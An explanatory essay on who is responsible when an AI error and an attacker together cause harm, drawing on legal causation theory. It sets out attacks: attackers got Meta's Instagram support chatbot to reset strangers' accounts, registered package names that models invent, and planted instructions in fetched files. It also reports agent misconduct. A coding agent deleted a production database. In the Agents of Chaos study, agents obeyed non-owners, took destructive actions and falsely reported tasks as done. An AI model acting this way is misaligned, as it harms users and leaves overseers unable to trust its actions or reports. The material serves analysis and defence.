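# Who is responsible when an AI error and an attacker together cause harm

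## What a compound incident is

A compound incident is one in which an AI system makes an error, a person deliberately exploits it, and the resulting harm would not have happened without both. In a typical example, a thief gets a customer-service chatbot to hand over somebody else's account. Who is responsible for such incidents has become a pressing question because companies now let AI systems reset passwords, run code or delete files. Such a system can do damage by itself when it errs, and anyone who finds out about its errors can exploit them.

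After a compound incident, everyone involved can blame someone else. The company that ran the system can blame the criminal, or the supplier if it bought its AI model from one. The criminal can blame the company, since the attack depended on its mistake. Philosophers, safety engineers, courts and the people who maintain incident databases all have methods for determining cause and blame in such cases, but these methods sometimes give different answers.

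### The parties and the two questions

The developer builds or trains the AI model or system. The deployer puts it to use in a particular setting and sets its permissions. A user is a person who uses it for its ordinary purpose. An attacker deliberately exploits it, often through the same chat window as ordinary users. The victim bears the harm and may never have interacted with the system.

One company can be both developer and deployer, and several companies can share the developer's role. The consultant Brinsa (2026) notes in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that a model maker, an application company, a systems integrator and a corporate customer may all do development work, each controlling a different part of what the system does. Sources also differ in how they use "deployer". The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists "hackers" as deployers of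 a Meta chatbot, along with Meta and Instagram (*Incident 1510*, 2026). Those hackers gave the chatbot no permissions, so by the definitions above they were attackers and Meta was the deployer.

In a compound incident, the AI system's error and the attack are each what lawyers call a but-for cause, a factor without which the harm would not have happened. It is not enough that the harm required the AI system, because many crimes would be impossible without some tool that worked perfectly.

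Suppose a fraudster uses a voice-cloning tool to imitate a woman's son on the telephone and persuades her to wire money. The tool made no error, because it copied the voice accurately, as its maker intended, so this is pure misuse rather than a compound incident. It would be a compound incident if the maker had built in a check against cloning people without their consent and the fraudster had exploited a fault in that check.

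A pure failure involves an error but no attacker. In April 2026, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in the programming tool Cursor took nine seconds to delete the production database of PocketOS, a small maker of car-rental software, causing a 30-hour outage, according to the OECD incident monitor's entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Abdelwahab gave the hosting company's account, without naming the customer, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. In that account, nobody had told the agent to delete anything, but it found an access token on the user's machine that gave far wider access than the work required, and it sent a delete command that took effect at once. The hosting company later recovered the data. Several people made decisions that contributed to the loss, but none of them was trying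 to cause it.

### The Instagram hijackings of 2026

In the spring of 2026, attackers took over Instagram accounts through an AI support assistant that Meta, Instagram's owner, had introduced for account problems. Meta (2026) announced the worldwide launch in March and promised that the assistant would resolve such problems "from start to finish". It said the assistant could reset passwords within Facebook and would later be able to do so within Instagram. Meta had also begun to offer the assistant to people who could not log in to either service, starting with some cases in the United States and Canada.

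It was needed. Two years earlier, state attorneys general, who enforce consumer-protection law in each American state, had written to Meta about stolen accounts. Their letter quoted an Instagram business owner who had tried every channel and never got an answer.

Krebs on Security (2026), a news site about computer crime, described the attack based on a video that pro-Iranian hackers had posted on the messaging service Telegram. The attacker first used a VPN, which disguises where an internet connection comes from, to appear to be in or near the target's home town. The attacker then requested a password reset for the target's account, chose to chat with the AI assistant, and asked it to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sent that address a one-time code, which the attacker could use to set a new password.

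404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, the first news report of the hijackings, quoted a request from one of the videos. It began "Just link my new email address" and then gave the target's username and the attacker's address. The VPN seems to have mattered because, as Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) reported, the assistant relied on the account holder's usual location before offering help.

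Meta gave its own version of events on 5 June, in letters to state attorneys general. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), the letter to Nebraska, calls the tool "High Touch Support" and explains that people locked out of their accounts could use it to request a password-reset link by email. The system should have compared the address supplied with the one on file and rejected the request if they differed, but it did not do this properly, so someone who supplied an address with no connection to the account still received a reset link. The hackers' video shows a code rather than a link, but the same check is missing in both versions.

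The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) dates the breach to 17 April 2026 and its discovery to 31 May. Attackers therefore had more than six weeks, and may have had longer, since Engadget, citing 404 Media, reported that people on Telegram had been discussing the weakness since March. The end date is not quite certain either. Meta told the attorneys general that it disabled the tool and cancelled outstanding reset links on the day it identified the exploitation, and a Meta spokesman declared the problem fixed on 1 June. But The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* (2026) relayed reports from the next day that users were still losing accounts and that people on Telegram claimed the method still worked.

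Some intruders posted pro-Iranian images on the dormant Obama White House account and on the account of the most senior enlisted member of the US Space Force. Others targeted short usernames, which collectors buy, and the hackers estimated that their haul would resell for more than half a million dollars. For ordinary victims, the more serious loss may have been privacy. An intruder could have read their direct messages and seen their date of birth, email address and any linked accounts, though Meta wrote that it did not know what personal information, if any, the intruders had accessed.

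The Maine listing gives the number of people affected as 20,225, including 30 Maine residents. As SecurityWeek pointed out, this number is better read as the maximum number of takeover victims, although this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* treated everyone counted as a victim. Meta counted users whose password the tool had reset, who had not turned on two-factor authentication, and whose account an unauthorised party had "likely" got into. Meta added that the rightful owners may have made some of these logins.

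An owner who has lost an old email address can supply a new one and get back into their own account because of the same missing check, and nobody is worse off. The error did harm only when an attacker used it. If the check had worked, the attacker would have received no link. Neither the error nor the attacker would have caused the harm alone, so the hijackings count as a compound incident, provided that the missing check was an error of the AI system, which Meta's letter puts in some doubt.

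Reports also conflicted on whether two-factor authentication protected people. This feature requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to the owner's phone. According to Meta's letter, an attacker with a new password could log in only if the owner had not enabled it. Krebs on Security reported that the hackers also said their method failed on every account with this protection. Engadget corrected its article on 10 June to clarify that attackers had triggered password resets on protected accounts but had not taken them over. However, Jane Manchun Wong, a researcher known for taking apps apart, claimed to have lost a secondary account with a four-letter name despite having the protection switched on, Android Authority reported.

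The figure of 20,225 cannot show whether two-factor authentication stopped this method, because Meta excluded accounts with that protection from the start. The hackers' admission is stronger evidence, since they were advertising their method and had no obvious reason to understate it. Wong's account may have been hacked in some other way. Meta says the same of the Obama White House account, which it agrees was hacked. Two-factor authentication probably stopped this method, which leaves the loss of Wong's account unexplained.

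### What Meta said went wrong

"The tool itself worked properly and functioned as intended," Meta wrote to the attorneys general, and it blamed the failure on "a bug in a separate code path". This technical explanation also allocates cause. It places the fault outside the AI tool and leaves only an ordinary programming bug and some unauthorised third parties as causes.

Porter, Ryan and colleagues observed in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) that how people describe an event often influences where they place responsibility for it. An investigator who describes an event as a chatbot giving strangers control of other people's accounts will start with the decision to let a chatbot do that. One who describes it as a failed email check will start with whoever wrote the check, and may never get to the decision about the chatbot.

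A fair argument supports Meta's description. A language model that takes instructions from whoever is typing is a poor judge of identity. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher whom Krebs on Security interviewed, compared such bots to human support staff, whom fraudsters have long talked into granting access. A careful engineer would so put the identity check outside the conversation, in fixed code that persuasion can't change. If Meta did this and the code had a bug, the assistant did its job by passing on a request, and the failure was in conventional software.

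However, the letter is inconsistent about whether the faulty code path was separate from the tool. Its first sentence places the vulnerability "in an Instagram account recovery support tool", the same tool it describes as working properly. Its list of remedies includes disabling the tool, which also took the faulty code path out of service, so the two were hardly separate in any way that would matter to a victim.

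Outside observers explained the failure differently. The OECD's *Hackers Exploit Meta AI Chatbot to Hijack Instagram Accounts* (2026), whose text is itself AI-generated, attributes the harm to a malfunction in the chatbot's "security logic". The software developer Simon Willison (2026) blamed the design, objecting that Meta had connected its support system to a chatbot able to "fast-forward through the entire account recovery process". The Next Web blamed the loss of the identity check that human agents would have made before changing an email address. These explanations are compatible, since either a working check or an assistant without the power to start a reset would have prevented the hijackings.

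The hijackings count as a compound incident if the AI system includes the code that carried out the assistant's actions. If the system is the language model alone, criminals exploited a bug in ordinary software, and the case falls outside the definition. The broader reading is more sensible because Meta deployed the assistant and that code together, and attackers dealt with the whole. A model error is an output, omission or action of an AI system that departs from its intended task or from what could reasonably be expected of it. Sending a reset link to a stranger is such an action, whichever component was at fault, and Meta wrote in its own letter that "the system" sent the link "incorrectly".

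The distinction makes little difference to which company has to explain the failure, because the assistant and the recovery code were both Meta's. If Meta had bought the assistant from a supplier, the same sentence would have meant that the fault lay with Meta as deployer and not with the supplier.

Companies can also do the opposite and treat the AI itself as the culprit. Brinsa reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer-protection agency, promised in September 2026 to resist "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". Ferguson's remarks have no legal force, but the PocketOS deletion supports his concern. Headlines about a rogue agent drew attention away from the token that made the deletion possible.

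### Five senses of "responsible"

Part of the difficulty is that "responsible" has several meanings, which people easily confuse. Porter and colleagues, a group of computer scientists and lawyers at the University of York, separate these meanings using a scheme from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. Five senses matter for compound incidents.

- Having caused the harm. The bar is low: a party need only be a cause, not the sole or the most important one. The attackers and Meta both caused the hijackings. So, in this thin sense, did account holders who had left two-factor authentication off, since with it on the attacker could not have logged in. Nothing follows yet about whether any of them did wrong.

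- Having had a duty. Duties come with a role, and Porter and colleagues hold that it is fair to impose one only if it is clear, suited to the context, feasible and free of conflict with the party's other duties. Checking that a reset link goes to the right person would seem to pass easily. Meta also had notice of the general danger. In the March 2024 letter from the attorneys general, NAAG (2024), the National Association of Attorneys General, published the warning that account takeovers on Meta's platforms were so frequent and persistent as to put the company "in a league of its own". That was before the AI assistant existed, so it is evidence of a duty to guard accounts and not of any specific knowledge about chatbots.

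- Being legally liable. Here the law attaches a sanction, either punishment or compensation. In negligence, the most widely used ground for such claims in common-law countries, the victim must show that the other party owed a duty of care, breached it, and by the breach caused the harm. Having caused the harm is therefore not enough, and neither is having had a duty.

- Deserving blame. The party must have been a cause of the harm, have acted voluntarily and without undue pressure, have been able to foresee the consequences, and have fallen short of a moral duty or of a standard that others could reasonably expect. The attackers meet all of these conditions. For Meta the argument would be about what it could have foreseen and how carefully it tested the email check.

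- Having to answer for it. A party that caused an outcome freely and could have foreseen it owes others an account of its reasons. The account may turn out to be a good one, in which case no blame follows. A company can thus owe its users an explanation for a failure even if, having heard it, they would not hold the failure against the company.

An AI system can be responsible in very few of these ways. It can be a cause and have tasks, but it cannot be liable because it is not a legal person. Porter and colleagues also take the usual view among philosophers that it is not a moral agent and so cannot be blamed. Calling Meta's assistant responsible for the hijackings can therefore mean only that it was one of their causes. Any further responsibility must rest with people or institutions.

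Problems arise when people treat a finding of responsibility in one sense as a finding in another. Porter and colleagues give the example of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test vehicle killed in Arizona in 2018. A court sentenced the safety driver for endangerment. Prosecutors said that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled with the family out of court. Porter and colleagues think the driver was negligent, but she alone carried the legal liability, and the focus on her made it easier to overlook earlier omissions, such as a poor safety culture and missing safeguards in the vehicle.

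In a compound incident, the attacker is usually the person nearest to the harm. Blaming the attacker is fair, which if anything makes it easier to overlook everyone else. The Instagram hijackers acted deliberately, but that doesn't settle whether Meta should have tested the email check before letting an assistant send password resets.

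## Errors that attackers wait for and errors they provoke

How much a company could have tested beforehand depends on how the error came about. Awaited errors occur in ordinary use, and an attacker who has noticed them prepares to profit from the next one. Provoked errors occur only because of something the attacker typed or planted. An error is awaited if the system would have made it without the attacker, as when a coding model recommends software that doesn't exist. Meta's assistant made a provoked error when it sent out reset links for strangers' accounts because attackers asked it to.

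An attacker who relies on the system making an error on its own has usually finished acting before the victim appears. The victim then acts last, making a normal request and accepting the answer, which makes it easy to blame them for not checking it. When an attacker provokes an error in conversation with the system, there may be nobody else present who could have stopped it.

Developers can find awaited errors more easily than provoked ones. Before release, they can give a model thousands of ordinary requests and count the mistakes. A developer that has this count, or could easily have got it, will struggle to argue that the error was unforeseeable. Provoked errors are harder to sample because testers can try only the attacks they think of. Users can see an awaited error on their screen, even if the wrong answer looks plausible, but the text that provokes an error may be in a document they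 never open.

### Invented software packages

Programmers install packages, which are ready-made pieces of code, from public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Language models that write code sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. This is usually harmless because the installation fails. But an attacker who knows which names a model tends to invent can publish malicious code under one of them. The installation then succeeds, and the malicious code runs on the user's computer. A coding agent with permission to install packages may do so without asking anyone. Security researchers call the practice slopsquatting, after typosquatting, in which attackers register likely misspellings of popular names.

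Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, made the first large measurement of how often models name packages that don't exist. They gave 16 models coding tasks, roughly half taken from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and half written by a model from the descriptions of popular packages. The models produced 576,000 code samples. The researchers collected package names from the install commands in each sample and by asking the model which packages the code or the task required. They checked the names against lists of all packages on PyPI and npm in January 2024. The models had named packages 2.23 million times, and in 19.7% of those cases the package did not exist. The invented names included 205,474 different ones.

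That 19.7% figure is now out of date. Thirteen of the 16 models were open-source ones from 2023 and 2024, and 21.7% of the packages in their output did not exist, compared with 5.2% for the three commercial models, all from OpenAI.

An attacker also needs the model to repeat the same error. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. In 43% of cases the same name came back every time, and in 39% it never came back. A large minority of these errors were regular enough that an attacker could plan around them and a developer who looked would have found them.

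Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 and checked the answers against the live package registries. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of package mentions were of packages that did not exist, about the same rate as for commercial models in 2024. The one model with downloadable weights did no worse than the others. The five models had 104 invented names in common, so an attacker who registered one could reach the customers of several AI companies at once.

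Small models that people run on their own computers can do worse, depending largely on the request. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) built a detector for suspect packages and tested it on an eight-billion-parameter model with 300 prompts. On routine coding tasks, the model still recommended a suspect package after a second try in 0 to 10% of cases. On prompts designed as bait, such as a request for the newest and most capable library for some purpose, it did so in 40 to 73% of cases.

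Raj and Sahu also report that half of the names their detector flagged were already on PyPI, but this does not show that attackers had taken them. The most frequently flagged name, "pil", is how programs correctly refer to Pillow, a well-known image package, and several others on the list are of the same kind. Churilov removed such names from his own count as false alarms.

Models also get the addresses of real projects wrong. On GitHub, the main site for sharing code, an address consists of an owner's name and a project's name, and people who ask an assistant to fetch a project often give only the project's name. Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, use the term "HalluSquatting" for attacks that exploit this gap. They asked six models for the addresses of 15 popular projects, a hundred times each. The models named the wrong owner in 0.9% of answers for projects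 from 2018 or earlier and in 92.4% for projects created in 2025, probably because the 2025 projects were too new to be in the training data. In 27% of the answers about new projects, the supposed owner did not exist and anyone could have registered the name.

The same thing happens with "skills", add-ons that teach an AI agent a new task. *Skills That Don't Exist* (2026) found that, in tests, models repeated some invented skill names in up to 7.8 of 10 attempts. An attacker who had registered the 500 most common names would have covered 57% of the cases.

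### Attacks, near misses and demonstrations

The evidence that criminals could exploit package names invented by AI models is much stronger than the evidence that they have done so. The largest documented attack is PhantomRaven, a set of 126 malicious npm packages that stole developers' credentials. The security company Koi discovered it in October 2025, and people or their tools had installed the packages more than 86,000 times. Infosecurity Magazine's *Npm Malware Uses Invisible Dependencies to Infect Dozens of Packages* reported that the attackers had chosen package names to exploit the ones that models invent. However, the installation count doesn't show how many victims were following an AI's suggestion, and some may have mistyped a name.

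Churilov looked for attackers by checking what had become of the names his models invented. Within about six months, somebody had registered 25 of 2,282 names, or about 1%, and at least one of the new packages contained malware. At least 23 other names that the models suggested had hosted malware before the registries removed it. Some of this may be the work of researchers. Churilov relied on records from a public database, and according to OpenSourceMalware, people hunting for security flaws to earn rewards accounted for between 25% and 41% of the malicious packages entering that database between October 2024 and January 2025.

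He also accidentally published part of his data, and his list of names invented by all five models was public for six months. Those names were registered no more often than comparable unpublished ones. The comparison was small and could have detected only a large increase, from about 1% to about 10%, but it gives no sign that attackers were rushing to use such lists.

Sometimes an error falls short of a compound incident only because no attacker has exploited it. In one near miss, Eriksen's *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* reported in January 2026 that 237 GitHub projects contained instructions telling AI agents to install a package whose name had been invented. Aikido, the security company where Eriksen works, traced the name to a single batch of 47 AI-written skills, which other people had then copied. Eriksen registered the name himself before an attacker did, and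 saw agents trying to install the package.

In the other case, an attacker had already published a malicious package. Churchill (2026), in *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist*, relays press reports that an engineer at the software firm Softjourn almost installed malware that a coding agent had recommended. Company rules required a manual check of any package an AI suggested. The engineer found that the project was a few days old and had hardly any downloads, and did not install it.

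Researchers have tested the idea with harmless packages. One of them, Bar Lanyado, registered a package under a name that models kept inventing, and it was downloaded more than 30,000 times in three months. Alibaba had copied the install command into its instructions. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reported a similar experiment with the documentation files that websites now publish for AI agents. Researchers found 120 files that pointed to unregistered packages or web domains, and they registered some of the names. Within an hour, systems at a Fortune 500 company had installed one of the packages. Some of the names may have come from human mistakes or from packages that had since been renamed, rather than from AI errors.

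### What each party could have checked

Four parties had a chance to break the chain in the package cases.

- The model's developer could have measured the problem. Churilov estimates that his whole study cost about $1,160 in model fees. Developers can also reduce the error rate. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), eight models, some of them very small, invented an average of 24.7% of their Python packages, but only 11.5% when they could look packages up. *PackMonitor* (2026) proposes catching invented names while the model is still writing them. Any method that takes the registry's list as the truth will, however, accept a name that an attacker has already registered.

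- The tool maker, which turns the model into a product that can run commands, could have made it search before fetching anything. Spira and colleagues tested this with an assistant from Cursor on five recent projects. When the assistant searched first, it got 93.4% of addresses right, and when it didn't, it got 0.9% right. It skipped the search about a third of the time. A tool can also hold back any package that is only a few days old until a person has looked at it, as Churchill recommends.

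- The registry could have blocked the name. PyPI keeps a list of prohibited names, and npm puts a placeholder where it has removed malware. But anyone with an email address can publish on either, and neither reviews first-time uploads. When Churilov sent PyPI an early list of more than a hundred invented names, its existing rules left 41 of them open for registration.

- The user could have looked the package up, although finding it on the registry proves little. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, points out that a model may recommend "tabula" for extracting tables from PDF files, and that PyPI does have a package of that name, last updated in 2012, which does something else. Some names that are valid in working code have no registry entry at all. npm's installation prompt doesn't help either, because, as Eriksen, in *npx Confusion*, observes, it looks the same for malware as for a legitimate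 tool. The package's age and download count are more informative, as they were at Softjourn.

The tool maker's check looks like the most valuable of these. It works with any model and doesn't depend on a busy person remembering to be suspicious. But a search can turn up the wrong project when two have similar names. In tests by Spira and colleagues, the assistant failed on one such project about half the time even when it searched.

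When Spira and colleagues reported their findings to the companies, many replied that the problem lay elsewhere. GitHub attributed the risk to what models invent and how agents behave, and called it "not a security vulnerability in GitHub.com". Anthropic said the report was about model output in other companies' products. Cursor said its reward programme excluded attacks of this type. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own machines, treats a skill as trusted once the user has installed it. But ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw's skills, agreed that invented names were a risk and said it was considering reserving the most dangerous ones.

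In most of these replies, the companies were deciding only whether a report qualified for a reward or counted as a security flaw, not who was legally liable. Each reply is defensible on its own. But if every company is right about the limits of its role, the user has to catch the error, and the user's check is the least reliable of the four.

### Instructions hidden in what a model reads

The best-known way to provoke an error is prompt injection, in which an attacker gets hostile instructions into the material a model reads. It works because a language model receives both its instructions and the material it is working on as text, and cannot reliably tell them apart. In a direct injection, the attacker types the hostile instructions into the system. In an indirect injection, the attacker puts them where the model will find them while working for someone else, such as in an email, a calendar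 invitation or a shared document.

In both indirect injection and slopsquatting, the attacker acts first and the victim later makes an innocent request, so asking who acted last doesn't distinguish them. They differ in the state of the system before the attacker arrived. In an indirect injection, the model would have done its job properly without the planted text, and counting its errors on ordinary requests would not have revealed the weakness.

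A single incident can combine both kinds of error. In the HalluSquatting tests, an assistant first fetched the wrong project, an error that attackers wait for. It then read the project's files and followed the instructions planted there, an error that attackers provoke. Spira and colleagues counted the two steps separately, and their results show that an assistant can be weak at one and stronger at the other. GitHub's Copilot Chat fetched the planted project in only 7 of 20 trials but followed the instructions in all 7. Cursor's command-line assistant fetched it in 17 of 20 trials but followed the instructions in only 6 of those 17. The attack succeeded about equally often against both, in 35% of trials for Copilot and 30% for Cursor, but Cursor would gain most from avoiding the wrong project and Copilot from ignoring instructions in the files it reads.

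The choice of model can matter at the second step too. The researchers planted a skill designed to give an outsider control of the computer. OpenClaw ran the harmful code in all 10 trials with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and in 4 of 10 with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Codex, which read the skill's code first and sometimes refused to run it. So developers have some influence over provoked errors, even if they cannot list all the attacks in advance.

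Attackers can provoke an error with text that contains no instructions to the model. 張 (2026) reports in the Taiwanese news article *幽靈依賴* ("phantom dependencies") that hackers linked to North Korea published decoy packages with documentation written to make AI models recommend them. The campaign, PromptMink, began in September 2025. Victims of PromptMink and victims of slopsquatting would both see a plausible recommendation for a package that exists on the registry. The developer's position is different with PromptMink, because the model had no tendency to recommend the package until the attackers created that tendency.

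### Agents that take orders from strangers

If an agent obeys whoever writes to it, an attacker doesn't need to hide anything. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied this with six OpenClaw agents, four running Kimi K2.5 and two running Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own isolated virtual machine, email, a lasting memory and access to the chat service Discord, where other people could write to it. It could run any command on its machine and rewrite its own instructions. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents, sometimes as ordinary users and sometimes as attackers.

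The study distinguishes an agent's owner, who set it up and controls its permissions, from non-owners, who have no authority over it. The agents did not reliably act on this distinction. Some carried out non-owners' instructions, and some were vulnerable to people posing as the owner. Across eleven case studies, the researchers also saw agents disclose sensitive information, take destructive actions on their own systems and, in one case, let an outsider take partial control of a system. Several agents reported completing a task when they had not. In a dispute over confidential information, one agent that had no tool for deleting emails disabled its email program without making sure that the information was gone.

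Other attempts failed. The agents refused to help forge an email, for instance, and resisted one attempt at manipulation. The researchers were looking for weaknesses and did not measure how often each kind of attack succeeds, so the study has no error rate to compare with Churilov's. The agents also had far more freedom than a cautious company would allow, including administrator rights in some cases.

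That freedom came from the people who set the agents up. Here, the owner is the deployer and the company that supplies the model is the developer. The developer can train a model to be more cautious with strangers, but the deployer decides whether strangers can write to the agent and what the agent can do if they mislead it. The deployer can make those decisions without knowing the rate of provoked errors. It can keep identity checks outside the conversation and withhold any power that would be dangerous in the hands of the least trustworthy person who can message the agent.

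## Whether causes can be divided into shares

When a deployer could have prevented an attack by withholding one permission, subtraction does not usefully divide the harm between the deployer and the attacker. In a compound incident, removing either the error or the attacker removes the whole loss, so each accounts for 100% of the harm and the shares add up to 200%.

Some harms can be divided among their causes because the contributions can be measured in the same unit. If two factories pour the same chemical into a lake, an investigator can compare the quantities. A faulty email check and an attacker's request for a reset link share no such unit. An investigator can separate the Instagram hijackings by account, but the error and the attack together caused the loss of each one.

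### The but-for test and its repair

Courts in common-law countries usually start with the but-for test, which asks whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. In the current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, the legal philosopher Michael Moore explains that the test appeals to people because they care whether someone's act made a difference when they assign responsibility. But nobody can observe what would have happened without the act. Moore gives the example of a tug on which someone has destroyed the life preserver before a sailor falls overboard and drowns. Whether the life preserver would have saved him depends on whether anyone would have thrown it in time, and near enough for him to reach.

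In the Instagram case, the answer depends on what we imagine in place of the faulty check. If the check had worked, the attacker would not have received a link. If Meta had instead left account recovery to human staff, some of the same attackers might have talked their way past them. Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, narrow the choice by requiring that the wrongful aspect of the defendant's conduct caused the injury. If the wrong was the faulty check, the right comparison is with the same assistant with a working check. Someone who thinks, as Willison does, that Meta should never have given a chatbot this power would make a different comparison.

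The but-for test fails when each of several causes would have been enough on its own to produce the harm. In the standard example, two campers each leave a campfire burning, and the fires merge and destroy a hunting lodge. Either fire would have destroyed the lodge alone, so neither camper's carelessness is a but-for cause. Ferey and Dehez (2016) point out in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* that courts hold both campers liable anyway.

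Compound incidents raise the same difficulty when two attackers choose one target. Suppose two people who have watched the same Telegram video get into an account at the same time, and each publishes the owner's private messages. If either one had not acted, the messages would still have come out. The harm could not have happened unless somebody exploited the error, so this is a compound incident, but neither attacker was necessary. A court that applied the but-for test strictly would have to find that the careless company caused the harm and that neither attacker did.

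In 1985, the legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a revised test of causation. *Causation and the Law* (Fumerton and Kress, 2001) calls his proposal the most successful and influential recent work on the subject. Under this test, which lawyers abbreviate to NESS, a factor is a cause if it is a necessary element of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the harm, even if other sets were also sufficient.

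The first attacker is a cause under this test. The set made up of the missing check, the first attacker and an account without two-factor authentication was enough to expose the messages, even leaving out the second attacker, and it would not have been enough without the first. The second attacker is a cause by the same reasoning, and the missing check is necessary in both sets. The second attacker would not be a cause if he had turned up after the first had already published everything, because there would have been no secret left to expose.

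Wright's test also matters for companies, whose part in a compound incident is often an omission. Suppose a supplier should have warned of a weakness and the deployer should have been reading the supplier's warnings, but neither did. Either failure alone would have left the weakness in place, so neither is a but-for cause, but both are causes under Wright's test. According to Moore's survey of Anglo-American law in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, courts mostly impose no liability when two culpable omissions overlap in this way.

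One criticism is that the test requires reliable generalisations about which conditions are sufficient for which outcomes. In an earlier version of the same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Causation in the Law* (2005), Honoré reports the objection that such generalisations are rare outside inorganic physical processes and that human decisions do not follow settled patterns. This is a smaller problem for the software in a compound incident than for the attacker, who may have had many reasons for deciding to act.

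Wright's test gives only a yes or a no, which is its main limitation for dividing causes into shares. In the example, the company and both attackers pass, but the test doesn't show who contributed more. *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes* (Wright, 2021) treats causation, legal responsibility and final liability as separate issues.

### Giving the whole harm to the attacker

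There would be no shares to assign if the attacker were the only cause. H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the best-known argument for something like this in *Causation in the Law* (1959). They held that the law takes its idea of a cause from everyday speech, in which people select a few of the many conditions an event needed and treat the rest as background. A house fire needs oxygen, but people say the arsonist caused it. On this view, when someone freely and deliberately exploits a situation to do harm, that act is the cause, and earlier carelessness only provided the opportunity.

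Lipton (1992), in *Causation Outside the Law*, recounts Hart and Honoré's example of a person who throws a lighted cigarette into bracken. The flames are about to die when a second person, acting independently, pours petrol on them and the forest burns down. Hart and Honoré hold that the second person, not the first, caused the forest fire. By the same reasoning, the attackers caused the Instagram hijackings, and Meta's missing check merely gave them the opportunity.

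However, Hart and Honoré made an exception for opportunities that people are known to exploit often. Someone who leaves a car unlocked overnight in New York is still a cause of its theft. Whether Meta falls under the exception depends on how broadly one describes the opportunity. Account theft was a familiar problem, but an AI assistant that sends reset links to strangers was new. The exception is harder to apply to invented package names, since Churilov found that only about 1% of the names he collected had been registered.

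Honoré defends this view in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy by arguing that people need a limited set of outcomes to count as their own. If every necessary contribution counted equally, a student's exam result would be as much the achievement of the parents, teachers and grant-giver as of the student. Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, also finds support in experimental psychology for the theory's two principles, that people tend to pick out abnormal events and free choices as causes.

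Lipton accepts much of this but thinks Hart and Honoré excuse the careless party too readily. He discusses another of their cases, in which a defendant negligently leaves a lift shaft open and a boy, pretending to be the lift operator, invites someone to step into it. We would certainly blame the boy and might not hold the defendant responsible, but Lipton argues that leaving the shaft open can still be a cause of the injury. In his view, carelessness is a cause if it significantly raised the likelihood of the harm, so the open shaft was not a cause if the boy was set on hurting somebody and would almost certainly have found another way.

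Lipton's test would distinguish between hijackings that look alike in Meta's figures. Someone who tried the assistant because a video made it look easy might never have stolen an account otherwise, and in that case the missing check was a cause of the theft. A professional thief with several other methods might have taken a valuable username even with the check in place. By this test, a company causes less of the harm the more determined its attackers are, which is awkward because those are the attackers it most needs to guard against.

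Lipton also explains why people can agree on the facts but disagree about "the cause". A causal question usually contains a contrast. The drought explains why India suffered a famine in one year and not another, but India's failure to store food may explain why it suffered a famine when other countries did not. Similarly, the faulty check explains why thieves could take accounts through the assistant when the check should have stopped them, but a short username may explain why they took a particular account and not others. A company and a prosecutor may therefore name different causes and both be correct, because they are answering different questions.

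Honoré reports two further objections to using everyday causal talk in law. The first is that its criteria may be too vague for difficult cases. If a careless driver injures a pedestrian and a hospital then treats the injury badly, it is unclear how abnormal the treatment must be before the driver stops being a cause of the result. The second is that a rule that works well for explaining an event may work badly for deciding who should answer for it. This second objection is more serious for compound incidents. The attacker's choice may well be the most informative explanation of a hijacking, but that is no reason to ignore the company that left the opportunity open. Courts have their own rules for when a later crime ends a careless party's liability, and those rules need a better justification than the way people ordinarily speak.

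### Two numerical measures

If both parties remain causes, one can still try to measure how much each contributed. The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, start from elections. If a candidate wins 6–5, any one of the six supporters could have changed the result. If the candidate wins 11–0, no single voter could, and each seems less responsible. They define a cause's degree of responsibility as

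1 / (1 + k)

where k is the smallest number of other things one would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause alone. In the 6–5 election k is 0, so each of the six supporters has a degree of 1. In the 11–0 election, five others would have to switch sides before one voter's choice became decisive, so each has a degree of 1/6. A factor that was not a cause at all gets 0.

These degrees need not add up to 1, so they are not shares. A but-for cause always has a degree of 1, however many other but-for causes there are, so the degrees of the six supporters in the close election add up to 6.

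Chockler and Halpern add a separate measure of blame that accounts for what a person knew or should have known. It is the probability-weighted average of the person's degree of responsibility across all the situations they considered possible. Suppose a company launches an assistant without testing its email check, believes there is a 5% chance that the check is faulty, and is certain that attackers will try it. Its degree of blame for a hijacking is 0.05 × 1, or 0.05. If it had tested the check, found the fault and launched anyway, its degree of blame would have been 1. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor in the same position who prescribes a drug without checking the patient's blood pressure. A lawyer would argue that the court should judge the doctor by what the reading would have shown.

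The second measure does produce shares. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 in the theory of cooperative games, which deals with how to divide a gain or a cost that several people produce together. Imagine the parties to an incident joining one at a time, in random order. Charge each party with the damage that appears when it joins, and take the average over all possible orders. With m parties, the share of party i is

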